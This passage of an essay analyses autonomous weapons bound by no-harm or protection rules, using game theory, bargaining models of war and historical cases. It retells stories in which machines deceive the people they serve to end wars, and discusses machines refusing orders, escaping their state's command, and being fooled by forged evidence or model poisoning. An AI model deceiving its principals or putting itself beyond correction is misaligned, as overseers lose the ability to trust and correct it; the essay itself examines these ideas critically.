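The game treats the two states as equals, but real opponents seldom are. Bouchié de Belle, writing in the Red Cross's law review, noted that human shields appear fairly often in conflicts where one side has far better weapons than the other. In the game, too, a weaker side has more reason to mix people with machines. If the northern state expected only 10 from an open battle, it would do better by mixing, against an opponent who kept people apart, for any *r* up to 85 instead of 65. The northern state also already holds the junction, so its mechanics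 can stay where they are, whereas an attacker would have to bring people along with its advancing vehicles. And if neither side can move, the border stays where the northern state wants it, so the southern state would probably get much less than half the prize.

Punishment for using human shields could change both governments' choice. With *r* at 40, a penalty worth more than 30 would make it better for each state to keep people away from its machines, whatever the other did. But a court could impose the penalty only when the shields were people the law protects, and the northern army could use soldiers as shields instead.

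The threat of retaliation might also help. Suppose the states play the game repeatedly, and each will mix in every later round if the other mixes once. With *r* at 40, a state that mixes first gains 25 in that round (55 instead of 30) and loses 20 in every round after it. The state does better by keeping people apart if it gives each round at least 56% of the weight of the one before. This assumes the armies fight over the province in small pieces. If one round of mixing wins all of it, there will be no later round in which to retaliate.

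### Getting past the shield

*Addressing the Use of Human Shields*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, reports that the use of shields is increasing. Its proposed remedies include stronger law and tactical ways around the shields. For machines under the no-harm rule, the most direct tactic would be to move the people without hurting them. A southern robot could carry off the mechanic, or drive him away with Canning's painful heat beam if the army was sure the beam would not burn him.

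Removing the people who shield a vehicle would not have to work every time. Suppose it works half the time, and a vehicle that loses its shield has to fight on ordinary terms. If *r* is 40 and its opponent keeps people away from machines, the northern state would then expect 22.5 from mixing and 30 from an open battle, so it would do better to send its people home.

Getting even half of them away could be difficult, though. A soldier can lock himself inside the vehicle. The peacekeepers in the former Yugoslavia were captives, so a heat beam would have hurt them without making them leave. Northern infantry could also shoot the robots that came to carry people off, and the robots could not respond in any way that might injure the soldiers. The southern army would need many cheap robots and would have to accept losing most of them.

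A simpler measure is a warning. A loudspeaker message an hour before an attack would help residents who did not know they were in danger and were free to leave, but it would do little if people had been placed near the machines deliberately. When Canning's machine tells a rifleman to put down his weapon, he has reason to listen because it may shoot. A machine under the no-harm rule can't make that threat, and if both sides know the rule, the soldier on the vehicle knows that the attack will not come while he stays there. The warning would also show the northern army where to send more people.

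The southern machines might do better to go around, occupying the empty countryside, jamming the northern vehicles' radio links and blocking the roads out of town with parked trucks. Without fresh batteries and ammunition, the northern guns would eventually be useless, however many people stood beside them. This is the most promising of the replies because it doesn't require shooting at anything near a person. It could give the southern state most of the province's land, and it would make mixing less attractive by reducing what the northern state could gain from it.

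It would work less well for the town and the junction, which the states are fighting over. The southern machines would have to let food and medicine through to two hundred thousand people, since cutting off those supplies would foreseeably cause injury. They would then have to search each lorry for batteries, and the northern army could give every lorry a human driver who refused to stop. A machine that may not injure the driver can block a narrow road with its bulk, if he has time to brake, but it can't safely force him off a wide one.

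The southern state might instead propose a rule that does not protect volunteers, arguing that someone who chooses to sit on a gun vehicle has accepted the risk and should not be able to stop a war by doing so. Some lawyers similarly say that civilians who physically block an attack lose their protection while they do it. Bouchié de Belle treats the status of people who act as shields as a question that needs an answer, and gives the example of foreigners who travelled to a war to protect power stations and other civilian property, then quickly left.

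Excluding volunteers from protection could work if governments found it much harder to use unwilling people. If *r* were 30 for volunteers and 75 for people the army had to force into place, the northern state would mix people with its machines under the original rule and keep them apart under the new one. But the southern machine would have to determine why each person was there. A conscript who sits on a vehicle under orders looks the same as one who asked to, and a resident may have agreed because soldiers were standing at his door. If the machine treats doubtful cases as volunteers, it will kill people who had no choice. If it treats them as unwilling, the northern army can keep using volunteers as long as their willingness isn't obvious.

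## Whether machines bound to protect everyone would fight at all

Under the no-harm rule, a southern machine that finds a soldier sitting on a northern gun vehicle can hold its fire and wait. Under the protection rule, it must also act to protect the soldier, the town's residents and the infantry of both states, who are all in danger for as long as the war lasts. The northern machines have the same duty to the same people, so it is not obvious what the two armies would still fight about.

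### The argument from a shared aim

Suppose one machine from each army faces the other in an empty field outside the town. Each must keep everyone in both states from harm. If that rule ranks above orders, neither machine has a stake in their governments' dispute over who should own the province.

Suppose that both machines have the same information and draw the same conclusions from it. They will then rank every outcome the same way, so a battle between them will not help. If a ceasefire tonight would lead to the fewest deaths, both will forecast that. If a northern victory would lead to the fewest, both will forecast that too, and the southern machine should let the northern one through.

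Each machine must also know all this about the other, and know that the other knows it. Otherwise the southern machine may fire first to guard against an attack the northern one was never going to make.

If these conditions hold, the two machines are more like fire crews from neighbouring towns than enemies. Their duty to act would give them reason to do more than refuse to fight. They could share maps, clear the roads for ambulances and take rifles from both states' infantry, if they could do so without hurting anyone. They would also have reason to stop the war together, since it is the greatest danger to people in the province.

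### Two stories in which machines end war

In Philip K. Dick's 1953 short story *The Defenders*, the robots fighting a war between Americans and Soviets stop as soon as the people move underground. The people stay there for eight years, making weapons for the robots, called leadys, because the surface is supposedly too radioactive for humans. Some American officials become suspicious when a leady comes down from the surface with no trace of radiation. They go up with a party of soldiers and find trees, farmhouses and a crowing rooster. The leadys have been destroying each new weapon as it arrives and photographing a model of San Francisco in ruins, while the real city stands intact.

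The leadys may not injure people, and they do not shoot back when the soldiers open fire. But while the visitors are on the surface, the robots seal the tunnel behind them with heat bombs so that nobody can go down and restart the war. One of the Americans has already thought of doing so, reasoning that because the Soviets don't know about the hoax, a hundred senior men could retake control and win.

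Dick's robots make peace because of both their duty to protect people and their theory of history, that hatred between nations has to wear itself out before humanity can unite. Since everyone has gone underground, the robots also never have to deal with soldiers riding on gun vehicles.

In Asimov's 1950 story "The Evitable Conflict", four supercomputers called the Machines run the economies of the world's four regions. According to LitCharts' study guide to the story, the economic balance they maintain has ended all wars. When members of an anti-Machine society try to undermine them, the Machines make deliberate errors that set those people back, and keep the reason secret. They have widened the First Law to protect humanity as a whole, a step the thought experiment leaves out. But even the strict protection rule might allow what they do, because it counts only bodily injury and the Machines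 could limit themselves to damaging careers and businesses.

In both stories, the machines keep the peace by deceiving the people they serve, though the stories are not evidence of how real machines would behave.

### How machines with the same aim could still fight

The assumption that both machines make the same forecasts is the easiest to doubt. Suppose both treat fewer deaths as better and differ only in their forecasts. The northern machine forecasts 100 deaths if the northern state wins the whole province and 1,000 if the southern state does, because its data suggest that southern troops would take revenge on the residents. The southern machine forecasts the reverse. Both forecast 400 deaths if neither attacks and the states divide the province.

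If only one machine attacks, its side wins. If both attack, each side has an even chance, and the battle leads to 100 further deaths because wrecked machines can't carry the wounded to hospital. The field is empty, so neither machine foresees that its own shots will hit anyone. These are the deaths that the northern machine forecasts:

| | South holds back | South attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **North holds back** | 400 | 1,000 |
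| **North attacks** | 100 | 650 |

The northern machine forecasts fewer deaths if it attacks, whatever the southern machine does: 100 instead of 400 if the southern machine holds back, and 650 instead of 1,000 if the southern machine attacks. The southern machine makes the same forecasts with the roles reversed. So both attack to save lives, and each expects 650 deaths, although both forecast only 400 if neither attacks. They are in a prisoner's dilemma even though they have exactly the same goal.

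The machines could avoid fighting by sharing their evidence. Suppose that, after comparing data, both forecast 550 deaths whichever state wins. An attack by either machine would then raise the number of deaths from 400 to 550 if the other held back, and from 550 to 650 if the other attacked, so both would hold back.

The machines can avoid war without agreeing completely. Suppose each forecasts 430 deaths if its own side wins, 670 if the other side wins, 400 if neither attacks and 650 if both do. Each should then hold back if it expects the other to hold back, and attack if it expects the other to attack. The southern machine could ask the northern one how its engineers had programmed it, but a machine built to deceive would give the same reassuring answer as an honest one.

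The owners can also supply false information. Southern officers who wanted a war could send their machines forged footage of northern soldiers shooting residents. The machines would then forecast a massacre if the northern state won, and they would fight without breaking their rule. *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us "No"*, a 2017 Scientific American article by Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz, describes a small version of this problem. Their robot refused an order to walk off the edge of a table because its sonar detected no surface ahead, but it obeyed when a person promised to catch it. The person did catch it, but the robot had no way to check the promise, and Briggs and Scheutz acknowledged that somebody malicious could have tricked it into a damaging fall.

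Today's AI models hold far more information than that robot did, but a machine at the front still depends on others for news of a city it can't see. Comparing evidence with the enemy's machines might expose a forgery, so a government that intended to forge evidence would cut the link between the two sides' machines.

If each army had to protect only its own state's people, the armies would no longer share an aim. Clarke recounts that in one of Asimov's novels, the robots conclude that narrow definitions of a human being would lead to "measureless destruction", and they decide to count every member of the species as human.

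A state might instead protect everyone but give its own people priority. Suppose both machines correctly forecast that a northern victory would kill 50 northerners and 500 southerners, and that a southern victory would do the reverse. If every life counts equally, the machines have no reason to prefer either outcome. But if each machine gives one of its own citizens the same weight as ten foreigners, the northern machine counts 1,000 weighted deaths for a northern victory and 5,050 for a southern one. The southern machine's totals are reversed, so each machine prefers its own side's victory even though they agree on all the facts.

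### A robot with two others to save

The shared-aim argument also assumes that a machine can recognise that someone is in danger and help them. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, tested this with small wheeled e-puck robots. One, robot A, had to cross a 220 by 180 centimetre arena with a virtual hole, 60 centimetres square, in its way. Every half second, a simulator on a laptop took about 30 moves that A might make next and predicted what would happen to A and any other robot in the arena over the following ten seconds.

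The program then scored the danger of each outcome. In the paper's illustration, 0 is safe, 4 is a low-speed collision and 10 is a fall into the hole. The other robot, H, stood in for a human and could not detect the hole. If H would be equally safe whatever A did, A chose a move that was safe for itself. Otherwise, A chose the move that put H in the least danger, even at some risk to itself.

On its own, A avoided the hole every time. When H was heading for the hole, A left its route and drove into H's path, which made H swerve away from the hole in every run. The team then added a second stand-in, H2, with both heading for the hole from the same distance. In 33 runs, A saved at least one of them in about 58%, including the 9% in which it saved both, and saved neither in the other 14 runs (about 42%).

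A failed because its predictions gave it no reason to choose one robot over the other, so it tried to rescue both at once and reached neither in time. Winfield's (2014) blog post *On internal models, part 2* describes one such run as having "really great dithering". The successful rescues depended on luck, because the robots never started from exactly the same places at exactly the same moment, and A sometimes detected the danger to one of them first and went to its aid. A simple tie-breaking rule would have prevented the dithering, but the team deliberately left it out, arguing that the choice of whom to save should rest on ethical grounds, not engineering ones.

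If a fire threatened both the mechanic and the resident across the street, a northern and a southern machine that trusted each other could save one each, but without an agreement both might go to the same person. Machines under the protection rule therefore have a practical reason to cooperate, as well as lacking reasons to fight.

Robot A did not quite follow the protection rule. To turn H away from the hole, it had to risk colliding with H, and Winfield and colleagues accepted that their design would sometimes compromise the ban on injury to prevent greater harm. Clarke notes that in Asimov's first robot story, the robot Robbie knocks the breath out of a girl while snatching her from the path of a tractor. Under the strict wording, a machine could not push a resident clear of a truck if it foresaw that the push would break the resident's wrist. An army would probably have to allow small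 injuries that prevent much larger ones, and it would then have to decide how much larger the prevented injury must be.

*An architecture for ethical robots*, a paper from 2016, describes four later experiments that applied the approach to a more complex machine. A humanoid robot followed a version of Asimov's laws and kept a second humanoid, again standing in for a person, from harm. This shows that the method does not depend on one type of robot. The experiments were still far from the conditions of a war, since nobody tried to stop the rescue. The 2014 robot also relied on a motion-tracking system for everyone's position and on a map that its programmers had prepared, and it could not respond to changes in its surroundings.

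The 2014 design also shows why two armies' machines might distrust each other. Robot A protected H because a few lines of logic ranked the predicted outcomes. A state could replace those lines with others that favoured the outcome most dangerous to the enemy, without making the robot's predictions any worse. A northern machine watching a southern one cross the field could not tell which logic the southern one was using.

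### Whether military machines should be able to refuse orders

To stop a war, a machine has to refuse the orders of the government that sent it. Writers on military AI already disagree about much smaller refusals. Arthur Holland Michel's 2026 essay *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons* considers a weapon that will not destroy a target because too many civilians are nearby, much as a chatbot will not explain how to make mustard gas. Many people would welcome such a weapon, and Holland Michel notes that Amnesty International opposes autonomous weapons partly because they cannot refuse an illegal order.

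Holland Michel objects that preventing people from breaking the law is different from enabling them to follow it. An officer whose weapon blocks his unlawful attack has not complied with the law, because he chose to break it. The more the machine enforces the rules, the less the officer decides, until what he does is neither compliance nor violation but "some third thing". Holland Michel accepts that the practical consequences may be the same either way.

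Those consequences matter most to the people in the town, who survive if the weapon reliably refuses, whether or not the officer deserves credit. The objection is stronger when the weapon is unreliable, because an officer who expects it to catch his mistakes may stop looking for them. If its sensors then miss the family in the cellar, nobody will notice them.

Lawyers have also asked which orders robots should refuse. Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, discuss robots that might refuse an order because it is manifestly unlawful, because it breaks the army's rules of engagement, or even because it seems immoral. Refusing manifestly unlawful orders would limit a state little, since its soldiers should refuse them too. Refusing orders that seem immoral would limit it much more, because people disagree about what is immoral. The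 protection rule would limit it further still, by blocking plainly lawful attacks on enemy soldiers.

Shany (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, argues that autonomous weapons could conflict with the humanitarian ethos of the law of war even if they strictly followed that law. A related article from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI points out how much force the law permits and that choosing not to use it is significant. A soldier may let a lawful target walk away, but a machine that refused only unlawful orders would shoot the target if ordered to. The protection rule would spare the target, but it would remove the choice that these writers value.

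A machine could also object to an order without having the power to block it. Briggs and Scheutz asked people to tell a robot to knock down three towers of aluminium cans, including a red one that it appeared to have just built. Everyone had it destroy the red tower when it obeyed at once, but 12 of 23 people left the tower standing when it protested, at last kneeling and making a sobbing noise. It would have obeyed a fourth order. Such a protest can change a decision while still leaving it to the person in charge. But an officer in a war has far more at stake than the people in the experiment did, and might soon learn to ignore a machine that objected on every mission.

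In 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, fought publicly over who sets a military machine's limits. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reported that the company restricted the use of Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, both in its contract and through safeguards in the models. The Pentagon wanted to use the models "for any lawful purpose". Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026). The disagreement was therefore mainly about who could rule out such weapons, rather than whether to build them.

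Anthropic refused to remove the safeguards. President Trump ordered the government to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a decision the company challenged in court. Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic's Soul Creates a Supply Chain Risk* reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, complained of "a different policy preference that is baked into the model". He feared this preference would leave soldiers with ineffective weapons.

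Michael's complaint would apply far more strongly to an army bound by the protection rule, because its machines might refuse to fight at all. Anthropic's position does not support such an army either. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that frontier AI was too unreliable to power fully autonomous weapons and lacked the critical judgment of trained troops. A machine that isn't reliable enough to choose a target without supervision also seems too unreliable to be trusted to decide when a war ends.

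Michael also worried that a rogue developer could "poison the model" and make it useless to the military, Fortune (2026) reported. An enemy could try something similar against machines under the protection rule. The southern state could stop the northern army without destroying it by feeding it convincing evidence that fighting on would kill more people than withdrawing.

The greatest drawback of the protection rule is that a machine able to stop a war is no longer under its state's command. This would be a benefit if the government had ordered a massacre, but only if the designers had made the machines impossible to reprogram. Nobody could then correct the machines if their forecasts were wrong.

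The rule also counts only injuries. Suppose the northern state had seized the province a year earlier and abolished its elections. If the southern machines forecast 400 deaths from a war to recover it and 50 from leaving it alone, they would leave it alone. The southern government, and perhaps most of the residents, might think self-government was worth the risk, but the machines would have taken the decision away from them. Even if the machines refused to fight each other, anyone prepared to hurt people could still coerce them. A northern general could threaten to shoot a hundred hostages unless the southern machines withdrew, and if the machines could not rescue the hostages, the rule would give them a reason to withdraw.

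The no-harm rule leaves a state with much more control. A machine under that rule may refuse one shot and then return to its orders, because it has no duty to act against its own government. A government that wanted its machines to spare people but remain under its command would probably adopt the no-harm rule without the duty to protect.

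## Why the side that loses a machine battle may refuse to accept defeat

A government whose machines follow only the no-harm rule keeps command of them and must decide what to do once it has lost them. Suppose the two states fight in open country with nobody near the machines, and the southern army destroys every northern gun vehicle without hurting anyone. The southern government then asks the northern government to cede the province. The northern government still has its cities, factories, infantry and crewed bombers, all undamaged by the battle.

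Gartzke expects many governments that lose a machine battle to refuse to accept defeat. He starts from a common view among political scientists that states usually settle disputes by talking, because fighting is wasteful, and fight when they disagree about what a fight would produce. They may disagree about capability, resolve or both. By fighting, they learn who was right and can then agree on terms. Gartzke argues that a battle between machines only partly settles these disagreements.

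### The opposite of a Star Trek war

Gartzke explains the gap with "A Taste of Armageddon", a 1967 episode of *Star Trek*. Two planets at war have replaced real weapons, which had become too destructive, with computer-simulated attacks. The computers calculate which citizens would have died, and those citizens report to "disintegration booths", while the buildings stay intact.

Such a war could settle a dispute about resolve, because one planet would eventually find the losses unbearable and give way, but it could not show which planet would win a real battle. A war between robot armies tests fighting ability but not resolve. The southern victory shows that southern machines fight better, but not how many lives either government would give for the province, because a government can send the same vehicles whether it cares deeply about the place or barely at all. Gartzke adds that sending machines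 may even look like a sign of weak resolve, since a state may have gone to war only because it had little to lose by fighting.

He doubts that the planets would keep their agreement. Each would gain by sparing its own citizens, and nobody could force it to send them to the booths. Each would also try to tamper with the simulation or argue for assumptions that favoured it. If they could agree on how a war would go, they would already know the result and not need the computers. This last objection matters less for robot armies, because real vehicles on real ground can surprise both governments. But enforcement is still a problem. The northern government may sincerely promise before the battle to accept the result, but once it has lost, it may gain by breaking its word.

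### A bargain over a prize worth 100

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight when they could agree on the same outcome beforehand and avoid the losses. In his example, two players can divide $100 by agreement, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each at least $31.

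That room for agreement can disappear if the states disagree about their strength. Suppose the province is worth 100 to each state, and each puts its own chance of winning at 60%. Those estimates can't both be right, because they add up to 120%, and the states' combined claims exceed the province's value by 20.

If war costs each state 20, each expects 60 − 20 = 40 from fighting. These expectations add up to 80, less than the province's value of 100, so any division between 40–60 and 60–40 is better for both than war. If war costs each state only 3, each expects 57. These expectations add up to 114, so no division of the province can satisfy both.

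| Cost of war to each state | Each expects from fighting | Both together | Combined cost against excess claims | Is there room for a deal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 80 | 40 against 20 | Yes |
| 3 | 57 | 114 | 6 against 20 | No |

More generally, if the states put their own chances of winning at *p* and *q*, and war costs each of them *c*, a deal is possible when 2*c* is more than 100 × (*p* + *q* − 1). If the states are equally confident and war costs each of them 20, a deal becomes impossible once each puts its chances at 70%. If the cost is 3, that happens at 53%. When war costs little, slight overconfidence on each side is enough to prevent agreement.

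The two governments could in principle correct their estimates by comparing what they know, but Fearon argues that they often won't, because each has secrets and reasons to keep them. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian weaknesses and knew more than Russia did about Japan's own little-tested army. A state that reveals such advantages may lose them. The problem would be acute for a robot army, since an engineer who explained how southern vehicles recognised their targets would also reveal how to fool them.

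A state's statements about its resolve are hard to believe because it has reason to make them whether or not it means to fight. In July 1914, Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an Austrian attack on Serbia, but a German minister expected "some blustering in St. Petersburg". According to Fearon, a signal is informative when sending it involves a loss or risk that a less determined state would not accept. Sending a column of cheap machines to the border is a weak signal by that standard.

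A machine battle can settle a disagreement about capability, provided that neither government has a better option than another machine battle. After the southern victory, both governments might put the southern army's chance of winning again at 80%. Their claims then add up to exactly 100, so even a cost of 3 each leaves room for a deal. The southern state expects 77 from fighting on and the northern state expects 17, so both would prefer any division that gives the northern state between 17 and 23.

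### What refusal costs, and what it offers

Gartzke writes that in a limited war, only the loser can hand over victory. The no-harm rule means the loser risks little by refusing. The northern state's 20% chance of recovering the province is worth 20. If fighting on meant losing 20, as it might in a war with soldiers, the state would expect to gain nothing and might sign without getting anything in return. If it risks only machines worth 3, it can hold out for terms worth at least 17. The southern government then has to offer generous terms or find a way to make refusal more damaging.

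Gartzke's example is the bombing of Iraq in 1991, which wrecked Saddam Hussein's palaces but did not make him leave Kuwait. As long as the coalition relied on coercion, the decision was his. Ground forces then drove his army out, and no signature was necessary for that. Southern machines could likewise occupy the open country around the junction without northern consent. Gartzke thinks cheap automated patrols could even make occupying territory attractive again, because holding down a population takes so many soldiers. But residents could ignore a patrol that was not allowed to hurt them. (Russian soldiers have surrendered to robots in Ukraine, though no such rule protected them.)

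The northern government can also attack other targets. Gartzke reasons that war is nearly zero-sum, so a side that is losing with one set of weapons and targets should look for different ones. A state that builds machines to keep its soldiers safe has also revealed that it is sensitive to casualties. He cites Somalia, where the deaths of 18 Americans persuaded President Clinton to withdraw, and concludes that losing sides will be tempted to attack civilians because few soldiers will be within reach.

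Changing targets does not always help, though. Suppose that bombing southern cities would bring retaliation and raise the cost of the war to 20 for each state. The northern government expects 17 from another machine battle, so bombing is worth more only if it raises the northern chance of winning above 37%. At 50%, bombing is worth 30 and the government should change targets, but at 35% it is worth only 15 and the government should keep fighting machines. The result depends on whether the state that has lost its machines still has bombers that can reach their targets.

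If they can, and the southern government knows it, the two states can still make a deal. Each state would expect 30 from the wider war, so the southern state could offer the northern state 30, keep 70 and avoid the bombing. But a northern government that did not intend to send bombers would make the same threat to get better terms. The southern government has learned little about northern resolve from a machine battle, so it may mistake a real threat for a bluff and offer only 20. Wargames suggest that leaders react less strongly to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft, but a losing government can also decide calmly to escalate because its machines have failed.

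The no-harm rule makes it more attractive for the losing side to fight on with human crews. A southern anti-aircraft machine could destroy an incoming missile but could not shoot down a crewed bomber, because that would foreseeably injure the crew. Under the protection rule, the machine would have to try to save the people in the city below but would still be forbidden to kill the crew. Only the target-only rule would let it fire at the aircraft. To defend itself, the southern state would need piloted fighters or missiles that people aimed and launched. Until the southern state had enough of these, the northern state could regain much of its lost military power by putting pilots back into its aircraft.

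Gartzke cites the Second World War as evidence that attacks would move from machines to people. Britain and the United States, both technological powers, entered the war hoping that heavy bombers would spare them the casualties of trench warfare. Their crews could rarely hit military targets, and the two governments moved to bombing cities. Japan kept preparing to resist invasion while its forces and industry were being destroyed. Gartzke credits the atomic bombs with changing its leaders' minds, though historians still dispute how much the Soviet declaration of war contributed.

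These cases are good evidence that governments that set out to limit casualties may later attack civilians, but weaker evidence that such attacks work. Gartzke himself says that gradual American bombing failed to coerce North Vietnam. The Allies in the Second World War also wanted far more from their enemies than a border province.

### Factories and power stations

Even a northern government that accepted 20 after the battle might later want more. Once it had rebuilt its army and again had an even chance of winning, a new machine war would be worth 50 − 3 = 47 to it. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. Both states may prefer a settlement to fighting, but the southern government can't rely on one because the northern government will later have reason to break it. Gartzke similarly warns that a victory over robots will be short-lived unless it causes further harm, leaves the loser behind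 militarily or stops the loser from rearming. The loser can also look for allies.

So the southern government has a reason to attack northern factories while it can. Gartzke thinks automation will make factories, rather than land and population, the main source of military power. He thinks this could make war more humane, because atrocities such as ethnic cleansing and forced migration have partly aimed to weaken an enemy's future armies, and they would lose that purpose if soldiers were no longer human. The winner might also destroy factories without killing anyone if robots staffed them. But a government with no robots left and no means of making more could still refuse to sign.

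The rule determines what the southern machines may do to a factory. The target-only rule lets them aim at "machines and weapons", which clearly includes finished gun vehicles on the factory floor. The presses that made their parts are also machines in the ordinary sense, but so are the turbine in a power station and the pump in a waterworks. If the rule covered every kind of machine, it would permit attacks on much of what people in a city need to survive. An army that wanted to spare people would have to restrict the rule to fighting machines, and most of the factory would then be off limits.

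Under the no-harm rule, the southern army could destroy an unstaffed factory far from any homes if the fire would not release anything poisonous, but one night watchman would be enough to stop the attack. The northern state could also buy vehicles from an ally, whose factories the southern state could not attack without starting another war.

Power grids are harder because the injuries come later and somewhere else. A missile that destroys a transformer at an empty site hurts nobody at first. Then water pumps stop, hospital generators run out of fuel and homes go cold. Suppose the blackout raises each resident's risk of dying by one in 100,000 a day. The province's 200,000 people would then suffer an average of two extra deaths a day, or twenty over ten days, although nobody could predict who would die.

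A machine that compared each person's risk with a fixed limit might approve the strike, since one in 100,000 is small, but one that added up everyone's risk would expect two deaths on the first day and hold its fire. Its designers would also have to choose how far ahead it should forecast harm. If it checked only for harm from blast and fragments, it would allow the attack because the site is empty. To prevent the deaths, the no-harm rule needs a forecast that covers the whole population for as long as repairs are likely to take.

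The southern machines could still cut a line that supplied only a tank factory. If the line also supplied a hospital, they would have to leave it alone unless the hospital had another reliable source of power. The protection rule would also require them to help restore power if a storm brought the line down and people were in danger without it, even if the repair restarted the factory.

### More wars with fewer deaths in each

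The low human losses that let a loser refuse defeat could also make governments readier to start wars, as Sparrow and Salinas feared. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, develop this argument while assuming that autonomous weapons comply with basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than conventional forces do. They still expect more attacks on weaker states and, between equals, more low-intensity conflicts, any of which might grow. A weaker state that can't kill the attacker's soldiers may turn to terrorism, assassination and attacks on civilians, much as Gartzke predicts.

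Even if each war kills fewer people, total deaths can rise if there are more wars. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an ordinary war kills 10,000 people and a machine war kills 100. If machine wars never turn into ordinary wars, total deaths rise only when more than a hundred machine wars replace each ordinary one. But if one in ten turns into an ordinary war and kills a further 10,000, the average machine war kills 1,100 people, and ten of them kill more than one ordinary war. If half of them do, the average is 5,100, and two machine wars kill more than one ordinary war.

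The paper does not estimate how many more wars there would be or how many would spread, which are the crucial numbers. Its argument is about incentives, and some of the history it cites concerns powerful states dominating weaker ones rather than two similar armies fighting. However, Fearon's model gives a reason to expect more wars between equals, because two sides that lose little by fighting have little room for a bargain.

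Simmons-Edler and colleagues recommend that armies keep a meaningful human presence on the battlefield alongside autonomous weapons, so that a state that starts a war still risks its own soldiers' lives. They also want governments to disclose what their weapons can do, and to give journalists and independent monitors access, because a battlefield without soldiers has fewer witnesses. The first recommendation is almost the opposite of Canning's, and under the no-harm rule it would bring back the stalemate over human shields.

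### Champions at Thyrea and Alba

Ancient writers describe states that agreed to let a small fight between champions decide a larger dispute. Unlike machines, the champions could die, but the two sides faced the same question of whether the loser would accept the result.

Herodotus, in *Histories* (translated by A. D. Godley, 1920), tells how, in about 550 BC, Sparta and Argos fought over Thyrea, a border district that Sparta had seized. They agreed that three hundred men from each side would fight and that the winners' city would own the land. The rest of both armies went home so that neither could help its champions if they were losing. By nightfall, only two Argives and one Spartan, Othryades, were still alive. The Argives ran home to announce their victory. Othryades stripped the Argive dead of their weapons and stayed at his post.

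The next day, both sides claimed to have won, Argos because it had more survivors and Sparta because its man had stayed on the battlefield. The argument grew into a full battle, which the Spartans won after many had died on both sides. The Argives then passed a law, backed by a curse, that no man could grow his hair long and no woman could wear gold until they recovered Thyrea.

The two cities had agreed on the prize and the number of fighters but not on what would count as winning. Two states with robot armies could avoid that mistake by deciding beforehand whether victory meant having more working vehicles or holding the junction. The Argives' refusal to give up their claim is harder to prevent. Thucydides, in *History of the Peloponnesian War*, describes treaty talks more than a century later in which Argos was still disputing the district. The Spartans first thought the Argive proposal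 "mere folly" but eventually accepted terms that let either city challenge the other to a battle for the land, as they had done before. Neither could issue a challenge while either city was suffering from plague or war, and the winners could not pursue the losers across the border.

Gartzke expects wars with heavy loss of life to be decisive and to end disputes. Sparta won the land in the bloody battle at Thyrea, but neither that battle nor the earlier contest between champions ended the dispute.

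The combat between the Horatii and the Curiatii was more successful at first. Livy, in *A History of Rome, Book I*, describes Rome and the nearby city of Alba on the edge of war. The Alban commander, Mettius, warned that the powerful Etruscans were watching and might attack both armies once they were exhausted. Each side chose triplets to fight for it, and both swore a treaty that the losers' nation would submit peacefully. Two Romans fell early. The third, unhurt, ran so that his wounded opponents would follow at different speeds, then turned and killed them one at a time.

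Alba accepted the result. Mettius asked the Roman king for orders, and the king told him to keep his soldiers ready to fight in case Rome needed them against the Etruscan city of Veii. But the Albans came to resent Mettius for trusting the state's fortunes to three men. To win back their favour, he encouraged Veii and Fidenae to fight Rome and promised his army would change sides. During the battle, he withdrew his troops to the hills and waited to see who would win. The Romans won anyway, executed him, moved the Albans to Rome and demolished their city.

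Livy wrote some six centuries after the supposed events and admits that his sources disagreed about which triplets were Roman. The tale is more legend than evidence, but it shows a plausible way for an agreed result to last for a while and then fail. A common enemy gave both cities a reason to avoid a full war, and the treaty set out who had won and what the loser owed. But Alba kept its whole army, and once its leader wanted to reverse the result, he looked for allies, as Gartzke says a loser can.

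The best case that losers can accept defeat comes from the eighteenth century. Whitman (2012), in *The verdict of battle*, argues that states then saw a pitched battle as a legitimate way to settle a dispute, much like a trial. On his account, this ritualised violence ended carnage better than later humanitarian law, which treats war as evil and has led to longer and more barbaric conflicts. StrategyPage's *Book Review* notes his point that such battles were rare and therefore more likely to be decisive.

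If Whitman is right, a loser may accept defeat because it recognises the winner's claim, even when it has the means to go on fighting. This is hard to reconcile with Gartzke's argument. But eighteenth-century battles are a poor model for a war without injuries. A *Maclean's* review of *The Verdict of Battle* mentions that victorious troops killed the enemy wounded and looted their corpses. A ruler who sent thousands of men into such a battle showed considerable resolve. In *Trial by Sword*, the historian Jonathan Sumption admired Whitman's learning but was wary of the book's thesis, and thought that a taste for paradox impaired Whitman's judgement.

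Territorial disputes were also different before the age of nationalism. Fearon notes that princes often bought, sold and divided land, while modern leaders can't trade territory so easily because their own people object. An eighteenth-century king might have given up the border province for a payment after one defeat, but a northern government whose voters regard the province's residents as fellow citizens would find that much harder, whatever it had promised before the battle.

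### When losing machines would be enough

Gartzke accepts that machine battles can settle some disputes. Any sacrifice can show resolve, so losing a robot army can too, if its owner values the robots highly enough. In the first bargaining example, where each state put its chances at 60%, a deal was possible once war cost each of them more than 10. The calculation is the same whether the states lose soldiers or machines worth that amount. A state that had spent a tenth of the province's value on its robot army, and kept sending it into battle, would show that it cared about the province.

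Very expensive machines, however, might never fight. Gartzke compares them with the British and German battle fleets of the First World War, which mostly stayed in port because neither government wanted to risk them in a decisive battle. He thinks robot forces too valuable to lose might deter war altogether, or a state might keep them at home and send people to fight instead.

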